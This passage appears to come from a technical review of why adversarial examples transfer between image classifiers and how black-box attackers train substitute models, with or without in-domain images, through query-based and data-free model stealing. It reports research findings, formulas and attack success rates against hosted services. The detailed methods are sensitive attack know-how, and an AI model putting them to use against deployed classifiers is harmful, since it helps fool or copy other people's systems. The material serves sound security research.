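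They call these regions adversarial subspaces and attribute transfer to the overlap between two models' subspaces. The overlap is much smaller for convolutional networks, where 2.24 of the 15.18 directions found on the first network transferred to the second. Mixtures of them still misled the second network 63% of the time. Some directions are also more useful than others. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) finds that, within a single model, the distance to the boundary grows with each dimension added to the subspace, and grows fastest over the first few.

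These measurements show how close the boundaries are, but not why. They are also averages, and *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that earlier work found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example will transfer to an unseen model.

### Gradients that point the same way

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a counterpart of the formula above for attacks with a limit on Euclidean length. If the loss is roughly linear around the picture, the attack raises the target's loss by

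ε · (length of the target's gradient) · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradients of the two models. The cosine has the same role as 2a − 1. The length of the gradient belongs to the target alone, and is a measure of how easy the target is to mislead by any method.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the target and the substitute on separate sets of 5,900 digits each, without querying the target. Across pairs of models, the larger the cosine, the closer the attack tended to come to what full knowledge of the target would have achieved. Attacks also transferred better on average from simpler substitutes, whose training penalised large weights, than from complex ones of the same type. This held even when the substitutes had only a fifth of the data. The researchers' explanation is that the loss surface of a complex model changes a lot from one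 training sample to the next, so an attack on it tends to exploit a quirk of that sample. However, attacks on simple substitutes need larger perturbations.

This would help explain why logistic regression did so well as a substitute against Amazon and Google after only 800 queries. It is less clear whether smoothness around the adversarial example itself helps. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes conflicting results on whether examples in flatter parts of the loss surface transfer better.

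Large networks are a problem for the gradient explanation. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet and found that their gradients were almost perpendicular to one another. Yet when they altered 100 photographs to mislead one network, each of the other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the altered photographs.

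These results are probably compatible because both the perturbations and the pictures were large. The perturbations were typically about 23 of the 255 brightness levels, and those below 2 levels transferred poorly. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the toy target had that many, with the same weights and the same margin of 0.5, an a of 0.505 would be enough at 8/255. Real margins are unlikely to stay the same as pictures grow, so the true requirement is higher. With so many pixels, two gradients can be almost perpendicular and still agree enough for an attack to transfer. Liu and colleagues also found that the networks' boundaries lined up well, which matters more than the gradient at the starting point if the attack moves far from the original picture.

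Recent work with smaller perturbations also suggests that alignment matters. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* measures how much two classifiers are sensitive to the same parts of the input. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers but consistently positive between classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Attacks also transferred better between the adversarially trained classifiers, and there a plain attack worked about as well as the strongest specialised transfer method in the comparison.

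*Defense That Attacks* also finds that adversarially trained models make better substitutes, which it attributes to their relying more on meaningful parts of the picture. Ordinary models rely on small local details that other architectures may not use. Attacks still transfer well between ordinarily trained models with closely related designs, such as from DenseNet121 to the larger DenseNet201.

Transfer thus depends on both models, as *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) concludes for programs that detect faked images. In that study, transfer depended more on a shared architecture for one type of attack and more on shared pretraining and training data for another. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the attacker chose an unsuitable substitute, so defenders should be cautious about treating it as evidence of robustness.

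### Fragile features learned from similar data

If separately trained models have similar boundaries and gradients, a likely cause is the data. Tramèr and colleagues found a perturbation that can be computed from the data without a substitute model. They shifted images of 3s and 7s towards the wrong class, along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

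They also showed that adversarial examples can fail to transfer between two accurate, vulnerable models if the models rely on different evidence. They started with a linear model and a quadratic model. Both were more than 98% accurate on 3s and 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels so that the values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The quadratic model can multiply pairs of pixels, so it could identify the class from the product of these two. The linear model could not use the product and still relied on the strokes. Both models were still easy to mislead, but neither one's adversarial examples worked on the other.

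*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) developed this into a general explanation. It defines a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct class, and robust if the correlation survives the worst small change to the picture. Many useful features are not robust, and ordinary training does not penalize a model for using them. Models that learn from similar data will pick up similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one model will mislead the others too.

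Their main experiment used CIFAR-10. They altered each training picture slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a particular wrong class, and then relabelled the picture as that class. To a person, every new label looks wrong. A fresh network trained only on these pictures classified 43.7% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10% and normal training gives 95.3%. Learning from the visible content would have led the network to wrong answers, so its correct answers must have come from what it learned from the perturbations.

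To connect this with transfer, they made such a training set with a ResNet-50 and trained five other architectures on it. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often misled the architectures that had learned most from this set. The explanation predicts this result, though five architectures are a small sample.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that the perturbations may carry faint traces of robust features. In a version of the experiment that chose the wrong classes at random, such traces explained at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. The objection is weaker against the 43.7% result, because robust features in the version that produced it point to the wrong class and should lower the accuracy.

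Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with shared features. The attack alters pictures to mislead one network while requiring that ten others, trained for the same task, still classify them correctly. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the altered pictures misled the first network into the chosen class 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack misled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the altered pictures, with their wrong labels, classified only 2.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Fragile features therefore cannot explain all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in reply that the result strengthens fragile features as an explanation of transfer, because the perturbations that did not transfer also taught a new network nothing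 useful.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. They attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, then ran the altered pictures through four others that differed only in their random starting weights. They scored each attack by how much it changed the four networks' average output, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between pictures of the two classes. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1, meaning they hardly affected the other four networks.

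| Largest change per pixel | Attacks that hardly affected the other networks |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks at the smallest size exploit a flaw peculiar to one network, but almost none do at 8/255. Larger perturbations therefore transfer better not only because of the overshoot in the linear example, but also because they are big enough to change features that other models use. The test is favourable to transfer, however, because the four networks had the same architecture and training data as the first, and a score above 0.1 does not mean that they changed their label.

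Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose that transfer can arise from how networks represent features. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features cannot all be perpendicular, and changing one feature partly changes others. An attack can combine many of these side effects. Two networks whose features lie at the same angles to one another have the same best attack direction, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other.

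Stevinson and colleagues measured how often attacks transferred between small artificial networks that had to fit several classes into fewer dimensions. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each training run arranged the features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs fixed part of the arrangement and raised transfer to 33%. When correlations across all the inputs forced nearly the same arrangement on every run, transfer reached 98%. Vision transformers trained on real pictures from different random starts also arranged their classes similarly, but the transfer figures come only from the artificial networks, so it is still partly conjecture that the same explanation holds for real classifiers. The researchers claim only that this crowding is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

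### Why a chosen wrong class is harder to reach

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the label the attacker chose. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted examples made with the methods available at the time were almost never given the chosen label by another network.

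Targeted attacks require the substitute and the target model to share more than untargeted attacks do. An untargeted attack succeeds if the picture crosses any boundary of the correct class's region, but a targeted attack succeeds only if the target model scores the chosen class above every other class. For example, the target model might give a picture of a truck the scores 2 for "truck", 0 for "car" and 1 for "ship". If an attack computed on a substitute to produce "car" changes these scores by −1.5, +1 and +0.5, they become 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the target model classifies the picture as "ship". The attack moved the scores for "truck" and "car" in the intended directions, but it succeeded only as an untargeted attack.

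Stevinson and colleagues observed such side effects when they made a vision transformer mistake a truck for a car. The perturbation also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". It would have different side effects on a model that arranges its classes differently, and a third class could get the highest score. This also fits the gap that Juuti and colleagues found between the two goals on MNIST.

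The size of the gap depends on how similar the models are. The 52.1% in Nakkiran's comparison was a targeted rate, but the networks had the same architecture and training data, and only ten classes. The 2018 review *Adversarial Examples* argues that differences in training settings hurt targeted attacks much more than untargeted ones, though it calls this an assumption that needs further study.

An attacker can close part of the gap by using several substitutes. Liu and colleagues computed each perturbation on a group of networks at once, and a network outside the group assigned the attacker's chosen label to a large proportion of the targeted examples. This is the reverse of Nakkiran's construction, because a perturbation that must work on every network in the group cannot depend on the quirks of one. Some of their targeted images also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial service with very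 different labels. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) describes targeted attacks that can work even when the substitute and the target have no classes in common. Such a substitute has no boundary around the chosen class, so the attack must rely on visual features that both models learned.

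## Why the method starts from in-domain images

Papernot and colleagues grew their training sets from in-domain seeds, and Correia-Silva and colleagues described such images as a requirement of the method. Whether they are one depends on what the images are for, and they have three uses in this attack:

- They start the augmentation in the part of the input space where people will use the target.
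- They make every class appear among the target's answers, so the substitute has examples of each.
- They are the pictures that the attacker finally alters.

The need for pictures to alter has nothing to do with training. An attacker who wants a classifier to misread a stop sign needs a picture of a stop sign, whatever the substitute learned from. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, trained second models only on unrelated photographs, but to measure transfer they still altered pictures from the target's own dataset. (Universal perturbations are an exception. Each is a single pattern that misleads a model on most pictures, so the attacker can compute it without having the picture it will end up on.)

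For the two uses in training, other images might do as well.

### The argument for staying near real images

The argument for seeds has four premises. The attacker can send only a limited number of queries, because queries cost money and a large number of them is easy to detect. The input space is vast, since M pixels with K possible values each allow K^M images. Only the decision boundaries near real inputs matter to the attack. Small changes to a real image produce images that are still close to it. If these premises hold, the attacker should use the queries on real images and images close to them.

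Only boundaries near real inputs matter, because the perturbation is limited. With ε = 0.3, every pixel of an adversarial example is within 0.3 of the same pixel in a real image. The images this close to a given MNIST digit fill at most 0.6⁷⁸⁴ of the input space, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, and those this close to any of the 70,000 MNIST digits fill less than 10⁻¹⁶⁹. Random pixels practically never produce such an image. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) puts the chance that a random input belongs to the training distribution of a CIFAR-10 classifier at 0.00001%, or one in ten million. That criterion must be much looser than lying within ε of a real photograph, but even by that standard 6,400 random queries would almost certainly include no in-domain image.

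How far small steps take an image from its seed depends on how many the attacker takes. Each round keeps every image and adds a version of it moved by one step, so after six rounds each seed has 64 descendants, counting itself. The number that are k steps away is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of six, so 42 of the 64 are at most three steps away. With λ = 0.1, those 42 lie within 0.3 of the seed at every pixel, which is as far as the adversarial examples may go from their originals. After ten rounds the average descendant is five steps away, and its pixels may have moved by half the brightness range.

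The argument also assumes, though Papernot and colleagues do not say so, that what the substitute learns near the seeds also holds near other in-domain images. They started from 100 or 150 seeds and altered 10,000 test digits. Two people's 7s usually differ by nearly the full brightness range at some pixels, so most of those test digits were not close to any seed in the sense of the last two paragraphs. The substitute therefore had to generalise, which requires seeds that are varied as well as in-domain.

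Images from elsewhere may still be useful, depending on the target. Shafran and colleagues explain why with a small example. Each input is two numbers, x and y, and the decision boundary is the line y = αx. Real inputs have x between 20 and 80. If the boundary is the same straight line everywhere, any two data points are enough to find α, wherever they come from. Now suppose the boundary bends at x = 20 and x = 80 and follows a different line on each side. An attacker who does not know where the real inputs lie must learn all three pieces, which takes at least six points. With two more bends, it takes ten. In-domain images are therefore most useful when the target's behaviour elsewhere is a poor guide to its behaviour on real inputs. For a logistic regression, such as the one Amazon used, the boundary between any two classes is flat across the whole input space, so in principle an attacker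 could learn it from almost any images.

### What happened when attackers sent noise

Papernot and colleagues used Gaussian noise to choose queries and report that the substitutes failed to learn. They give no figures, but suggest this happened because noise does not represent the inputs the target was made for.

Correia-Silva and colleagues sent their targets three million images of random pixels, and the answers were so unbalanced that some classes received no images. Their method evens out the classes by duplicating images from the rare ones, which is impossible if a class has none. An attacker who gets only hard labels can't easily work around this. If a digit classifier labelled every noise image an 8, a substitute could fit the answers perfectly by returning 8 for everything. Its output would be constant, so the attacker would have no gradient to use.

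Pal and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained second models on hard labels, using either 100,000 images of uniform noise, in which every brightness is equally likely, or 120,000 unrelated photographs from ImageNet. The table shows how often these models agreed with the target on the target's test images.

| Target | Uniform noise | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 20.56% | 98.54% |
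| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10.62% | 84.99% |
| Traffic signs | 45.53% | 93.68% |

Papernot and colleagues attribute the poor results with noise to the target rarely returning some labels. They tested nothing between noise and digits, so the comparison shows that the queries need some structure, but not that they need to be in-domain images such as digits.

Noise images can work when the attacker has more information about the target. Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, copied an MNIST classifier using 600,000 images of pure black and white pixels. The copy classified 95.93% of real digits correctly, against 99.03% for the original. But they knew the target's architecture and received full probabilities. The target rated 6 the most likely digit for only 198 of the 600,000 images, fewer than for any other digit, but the probabilities for every image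 contained some information about 6s, which hard labels would have hidden.

The kind of noise made a large difference. With about a tenth as many images, uniform noise gave a copy that was 11.72% accurate, little better than guessing. Gaussian noise gave 68.79%, and pixels set to black or white by a coin flip gave 76.58%. The best result, 98.02%, came from the Ising model, a model from physics in which each pixel's value depends on its neighbours. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this helped because neighbouring pixels in real digits are also related. Noise therefore seems to work better the more it resembles the target's inputs, even if it contains no recognisable digits.

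Roberts and colleagues also found a case where having answers from every class was not enough. A classifier of printed letters assigned at least 3,950 noise images to each class, but the copy trained on its answers was only 10.47% accurate on real letters and gave most of them the same label. The noise images were in a different part of the input space from real letters.

How much this matters also depends on the task. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) found in *Data-Free Model Extraction* that completely random inputs were enough to copy a classifier of house numbers to over 84% accuracy. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy was much harder to copy. Querying it with CIFAR-100, which has different classes but comes from the same large collection of photographs, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Querying it with house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and with MNIST digits at most 37.2%. So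 for a complex task, the queries had to look broadly like the target's images but could show different classes.

These experiments mostly measure how well the second model copies the target's answers. The transfer of adversarial examples might decline less than copying accuracy, since a poor copy can still have a useful gradient.

### Handmade digits and other people's photographs

Seeds from the MNIST test set might give the attacker an unrealistic advantage because they are so similar to the training images. Papernot and colleagues therefore also attacked MetaMind's classifier starting from their 100 trackpad digits, which lowered the transfer rate from 84.24% to 78.72%.

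The origin of the seeds may not explain all of this gap of five and a half points, because the MNIST substitute also had 50% more seeds and therefore 50% more queries. The trackpad substitute was also still improving when training stopped. Its accuracy on MNIST test digits rose by ten points in the last round, to 67.00%, while the MNIST substitute had levelled off at about 80% two rounds earlier. For both substitutes, Papernot and colleagues altered MNIST test digits. An attacker who had only trackpad digits would have to alter those instead, and Papernot and colleagues did not test how well that would work.

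Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, compared sources of images on a harder task, using the same number of queries for each source. Their target was a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 that returned only hard labels. They queried it with CIFAR-10 images, with images from CINIC-10 (which has the same ten classes but comes mostly from ImageNet), and with generated images of those classes. The table shows how often the second model agreed with the target on CIFAR-10 test images.

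| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

Images from the target's own dataset help most when the attacker can send few queries. With 45,000 queries, in-domain images from another source did almost as well. The models trained on those other images had an advantage, though, because Oliynyk and colleagues had pretrained them on ImageNet.

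They also criticise the comparison in Correia-Silva and colleagues' paper, where copies trained on unrelated photographs reached 98.8% of the target's accuracy on average and copies trained on in-domain images reached 88.9%. The unrelated set had about three million images, while the in-domain sets had roughly 20,000 to 270,000. The result shows that a very large number of unrelated images can make up for not having in-domain ones, but not that unrelated images are better per query.

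### How many seeds the attacker needs

Juuti and colleagues varied the number of seeds while keeping the rest of the attack fixed. They divided the images into three non-overlapping sets for training the target, supplying the attacker's seeds, and testing. For digits, they repeated this with ten targets, each trained on about 54,000 images, which left about 6,000 for the attacker. For traffic signs, the target had 36,629 images and the attacker 2,580.

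They scored each second model in three ways:

- Test agreement is agreement on the test images, averaged over the classes so that rare signs count as much as common ones.
- Random agreement is agreement on 4,000 images of random pixels.
- Transfer is the transfer rate of altered seeds, with changes of up to 64/255 per pixel, either to any wrong label or to a label chosen in advance.

The seed experiments used no augmentation. The second model was trained only on the real images and the target's outputs. Its training settings were chosen by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on four fifths of the seeds and testing on the rest.

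| Measure | 5 seeds per class | 50 seeds per class |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, test agreement | 70% | 93% |
| Digits, transfer to any wrong label | 20% | 48% |
| Digits, transfer to a chosen label | 5% | 16% |
| Signs, test agreement | 18% | 47% |
| Signs, transfer to any wrong label | 91% | up to 98% |

Using ten times as many seeds raised agreement by 23 points on digits and 29 on signs. On digits, transfer to any wrong label more than doubled and transfer to a chosen label tripled. When the target also returned probabilities, agreement rose by at most three points, but with 50 seeds per class, transfer to any wrong label rose from 48% to 65%.

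The traffic sign results suggest that seeds shouldn't be judged by agreement alone. With five seeds per class, the second model matched few of the target's labels, but 91% of its adversarial examples still fooled the target. It is hard to tell how much the seeds contributed to this without knowing how many signs the target would have misread after random noise of the same size. Similarly, Papernot and colleagues had found that their sign substitute with 500 seeds was less accurate than those with 1,000 (60.12% against 71.42%), but its adversarial examples transferred at least as well.

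Transfer to a chosen label is a stricter test. On signs, the success rate reached 25% with 50 seeds per class, but it had stopped improving after 20 to 30. Juuti and colleagues think this is because many of the seeds were photographs of the same physical sign. If so, the variety of the seeds matters more than their number, which would make sense if the substitute has to generalise from them to other pictures.

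Querying with real images is also efficient. The 500 real digits brought agreement to 93% with 500 queries, while the original attack, starting from 100 seeds, needed 102,400 queries to reach 95.1%. The number of seeds an attacker needs also depends on how well they train the substitute. With ten seeds per class and no augmentation, agreement on digits was 40.0% with the original training settings and 82.9% with settings chosen by cross-validation.

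Juuti and colleagues also ran an older attack that uses no real images. A quarter of its queries are random pixels, and the rest are points between them, close to the second model's decision boundary. They gave it 102,400 queries, full probabilities and the target's architecture. It had the highest random agreement of all the attacks they compared on digits, but its test agreement was 6.3%. The target gave the chosen label to only 1.1% of its adversarial examples, about the same as for random noise (1.0%). The second model had learned how the target responds to random pixels, which did not help on digits.

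### What the requirement amounts to

Papernot and colleagues say that their attacker has no knowledge of the target's training data, while Correia-Silva and colleagues say that the method requires in-domain images. These statements are compatible because the seed images can come from outside the target's dataset, as the trackpad digits did. The seeds also don't need labels. The target supplied them, although an attacker who draws ten examples of each digit already knows what they are. The attacker started with only a hundred images, whereas the alternative at the time was to collect and label a separate training set, typically with tens of thousands of images.

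In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) used even fewer images and no queries. For each picture they wanted to alter, they trained a small network on that picture and at most 19 others, all from two classes. Because an ordinary classifier would memorise so few images, they trained the network to turn every image into a fixed example of its class, which forces it to learn what distinguishes the two classes. They then altered the picture so that the network's output moved away from the correct example. With ten face images per attack and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, they reduced the accuracy of Clarifai's celebrity recognition service from 100% to 15.40%. This was about as effective as using an existing face recognition model trained on a large dataset.

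Correia-Silva and colleagues' claim is correct for the published procedure but false for attacks of this type in general, since Pal and colleagues obtained adversarial examples that transferred from second models trained only on unrelated photographs. However, an attacker without in-domain images usually needs many more queries. Shafran and colleagues, whose co-authors include Papernot, reach this conclusion for copying attacks. In their experiments, in-domain images mattered more than the method of choosing queries, and adding out-of-domain images to the in-domain ones helped little.

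In-domain images are harder to get for some targets than for others. Anyone can write a hundred digits, but Pal and colleagues point out that even a few medical images may be difficult and expensive to get. Someone who wants to make a classifier mislabel a particular scan must already have that scan, and can use it as a first seed. But someone who copies the classifier to sell its answers may have no scans, because customers will supply their own.

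## Attacks that do without in-domain training images

An attacker with no in-domain images can generate images and send those to the target. Random pixels work badly against a target that returns only hard labels, so *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) trains a second network, called a generator, to produce the queries. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and training changes which images it produces.

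### Training on disagreement

The attacker trains the generator to produce images on which the substitute and the target disagree, and trains the substitute to remove the disagreement. With T for the target, D for the substitute, G for the generator and z for the random numbers, the objective is

max_G min_D d(T(G(z)), D(G(z))),

where d measures how far apart the two outputs are. If the target returns only hard labels, d is the usual training loss, with the target's label as the correct answer. In practice the attacker alternates between the two networks, changing the substitute's weights to reduce d on a batch of images and the generator's weights to increase it. Once the substitute matches the target on one sort of image, that sort no longer gives a high d, so further training moves the generator towards others.

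The generated images do not have to show anything recognizable. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) concede in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* that neither their generator nor earlier ones produce images with meaningful content.

A generator's images can still fall into only a few classes, as noise does. Zhou and colleagues gave their generator a separate branch for each class and penalized it when the target gave an image from one branch the label of another. Training with this penalty requires the target's gradient, which the attacker does not have. They used the substitute's gradient instead, reasoning that the substitute comes to resemble the target as training goes on.

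On MNIST digits, the substitute reached 97.82% accuracy when the target returned probabilities and 83.95% when it returned hard labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it reached only 25.15% and 20.35%. Its adversarial examples worked much better than its accuracy would suggest. When they were made in many small steps, 59.71% of them misled the target in the probability setting and 28.42% in the hard-label setting. For a network trained on the target's own training images, the rate was 59.18%, with slightly smaller changes to the images.

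Replacing the ResNet-50 substitute with a VGG-13, a smaller network from the same family as the VGG-16 target, raised the rate from 59.71% to 93.13%. An attacker would not normally know which family to choose.

These results are also hard to reproduce. According to the notes in zhoumingyi's code repository for *DaST*, performance differs between machines even with every random seed fixed, and training on CIFAR-10 is unstable. In one logged run training collapsed, while in another the attack success rate rose to 80%. The published procedure also uses the substitute's accuracy and attack success rate to determine when to stop training. Measuring either requires in-domain images, so an attacker who had none would have to stop after a fixed number of steps, without knowing whether the run had gone well.

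### Estimating a gradient through the target

To train the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement between the substitute and the target changes with each pixel, which depends partly on the target. The attacker can estimate the target's contribution from queries if the target returns probabilities, but not if it returns only hard labels, which give no slope to measure.

Kariyappa and colleagues point out that a generator has millions of weights, and that the number of queries grows with the number of slopes to estimate. They and Truong and colleagues therefore estimate slopes only for the pixels of the generated image. The attacker owns the generator, so the rest of the calculation, from pixels back to weights, needs no queries. For an image x with n pixel values, the estimate is

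∇f(x) ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ n · [f(x + δuᵢ) − f(x)]/δ · uᵢ.

Here f is the disagreement, each uᵢ is a random direction, δ is a small step and m is the number of directions tried. Each direction takes two queries, however many pixels the image has.

Suppose an image has three pixels, and f has slopes of 2, −3 and 1 with respect to them. The attacker draws the direction (1, −1, −1) and finds that f rises at a rate of 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. The estimate is then a positive multiple of (1, −1, −1), which has the wrong sign for the third pixel. Drawing the opposite direction, (−1, 1, 1), would give the same estimate, because f falls at the same rate in that direction and the attacker multiplies the direction by the negative slope. A single random direction therefore gives a poor estimate of the gradient, but following that estimate still raises f.

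Truong and colleagues found that this is good enough. With one direction per estimate, the second model reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries, and with ten directions it needed 20 million to reach the same accuracy. When they reversed the estimate at random half of the time, accuracy never rose above 20%.

Accuracy also depended on how they measured disagreement between the two models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, but its gradients shrink as the models come to agree, which leaves the generator little to learn from. Switching to the sum of absolute differences between the models' scores before softmax raised accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1%. The target returns only probabilities, but taking their logarithms and subtracting the mean recovers the scores almost exactly, because the scores of the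 networks they tested averaged close to zero.

The copy's final accuracy was 95.2% on photographs of house numbers after 2 million queries, compared with 96.2% for the target. On CIFAR-10, it was 88.1% after 20 million queries, compared with 95.5%. These counts exclude the queries used to find good training settings, and the researchers say the attack can be sensitive to those settings. They were trying to copy the target, and measured the copy's accuracy rather than how well adversarial examples made with it transferred to the target.

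### Hard labels and smaller budgets

Later attacks that use only hard labels return to using the substitute's gradient. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, also save queries by guiding the generator with unrelated public images or, if there are none, with synthetic ones. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that the attack is not truly data-free because it uses these synthetic images, which are random shapes on coloured backgrounds. That is a fair objection to the name, but the shapes are not in-domain images. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black Box Attack*, add 1,000 to 5,000 real images to a data-free method and report competitive results even when few of the images show the same things as the target's training data.

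Pei and colleagues use no real images and far fewer queries. They argue that earlier generators waste queries on images that the substitute already classifies with confidence, because the target usually agrees with it on those. They train their generator to favour images on which the substitute's class probabilities are nearly equal, and to keep the images different from one another. They also get extra training examples without extra queries by flipping and rotating images on which the two models already agree, assuming that the target's label stays the same.

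| Attack | Task | Target returns | Queries | Accuracy of second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Digits (hosted model) | Probabilities | 2 million | 79.35% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Digits (hosted model) | Hard labels | 20 million | 90.75% |
| Truong and colleagues | House numbers | Probabilities | 2 million | 95.2% |
| Truong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 20 million | 88.1% |
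| Pei and colleagues | Digits | Hard labels | 5,000 | 80.24% |
| Pei and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Hard labels | 30,000 | 43.86% |

For digits, having no images is now only a modest handicap. An accuracy of 80% is about what Papernot and colleagues' substitute for MetaMind reached from 150 real digits, using more queries. Real digits still help more per query, since Juuti and colleagues reached 93% agreement with 500 of them. The handicap is still large for CIFAR-10, where an attacker can't get an accurate second model with few queries.

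Searching for the decision boundary improved accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10. Adding the term that favours nearly equal probabilities to the other two components raised accuracy from 41.9% to 43.8%. By itself, that term gave 23.1%, compared with 40.8% for the term that keeps images different. When used alone, it tends to produce images at the point where all the classes meet, so the substitute learns little about the boundaries elsewhere.

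This comparison used perturbations of 32/255, four times the usual limit for colour photographs, and much of the success at this size must come from damage that almost any large perturbation would do. Pei and colleagues found that 73% to 79% of their own adversarial examples misled the CIFAR-10 target. But when they ran Zhou and colleagues' method with only 250,000 queries, 43% to 59% of its examples also misled the target, even though the substitute was 11.92% accurate, barely better than guessing. The two methods differ more clearly when the attack has to produce a chosen wrong label. Zhou and colleagues' method then succeeded about 10% of the time, even with a million queries, and the newer method 15% to 32% of the time.

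Generator training also remains unstable. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) attributes this to distribution shift, a continual change in the kind of image the generator produces during the attack. The paper proposes training the generator to retain features that stay useful throughout the attack while still adapting quickly to the current substitute.

### Images from a text prompt

An attacker can avoid training a generator by using one that already exists. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, the attacker prompts Stable Diffusion, a public program that makes pictures from written descriptions, with "a photo of a" followed by each class name. The researchers made 200,000 pictures per dataset this way and trained a substitute on them, using the class names as labels. They queried the target only after this training, sending it some of the pictures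 once each, and then trained the substitute further on the hard labels the target returned.

The substitute was 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 before it had queried the target. Its accuracy rose to 81.5% after 5,000 queries and 87.86% after 200,000. Limited to the same 5,000 queries, five earlier data-free methods stayed between 10% and 13%. When the researchers skipped the first stage and trained the substitute only on pictures the target had labelled, it was 47.9% accurate.

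With perturbations of up to 8/255 and 150,000 queries, 70.79% of the adversarial examples misled the CIFAR-10 target, compared with 55.43% for the best earlier method. The abstract gives a success rate of 98.68%, and an appendix gives 99.32% at 200,000 queries. The 70.79% figure is safer to use because it comes from the comparison in which every method had the same budget.

This attack uses no real images directly, so it counts as data-free under the common definition. But a generated picture of a frog is still an in-domain image for a classifier that recognises frogs. Stable Diffusion could generate it because its developers had trained it on a vast collection of captioned pictures from the web, so the attacker relied on in-domain images that somebody else had collected. The attacker also had to know the class names. The method is therefore strong evidence that attackers don't need a private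 dataset, but it hardly tests whether they can succeed without information about the domain.

*Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (2023) reports that even then, the generated pictures follow a different distribution from the target's data, and the target recognises some much better than others. To correct this, its method finds generated pictures that appear to resemble the target's training data and uses variations of them to guide further generation. According to the 2025 work, finding such pictures takes a large number of queries.

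### Public pretrained models as substitutes

The easiest substitute to obtain is a network that someone else has trained and published. The attacker downloads it, computes adversarial examples on it and sends them to the target without querying the target first.

Most tests of this approach make it look better than it is. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, list 18 published attacks and find that researchers nearly always tested them on models that shared training data with the substitute, usually ImageNet. To remove the overlap, they searched Flickr and Google for ImageNet's class names and collected about two million photographs. They trained target models on some of these classes, with roughly 1,000 photographs per class, and attacked these models using published ImageNet networks.

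The attack reduced the accuracy of targets with 25 classes by 49.91% on average, those with 14 classes by 37.97% and those with two classes by 31.05%. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that two-class models are inherently more robust. A simpler possible explanation is that a two-class model reduced to guessing is still right half the time, compared with 4% for a 25-class model.

A public network can therefore work against a target trained on different photographs, but here both sets showed the same kinds of things, because the target's photographs were collected using ImageNet's class names. Both sets also came from the web, so they probably look much alike. As with Stable Diffusion, the attack still used in-domain images indirectly, because the network's publisher had trained it on more than a million of them. This is convenient for an attacker whose target classifies everyday objects, but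 it isn't evidence that the same network would work against a classifier of medical scans.

### Perturbation generators from another domain

Some generators produce perturbations, not training images. The attacker trains such a generator against a known classifier until its perturbations make that classifier mislabel most pictures. The trained generator can then alter a new picture in a single step, without computing a gradient.

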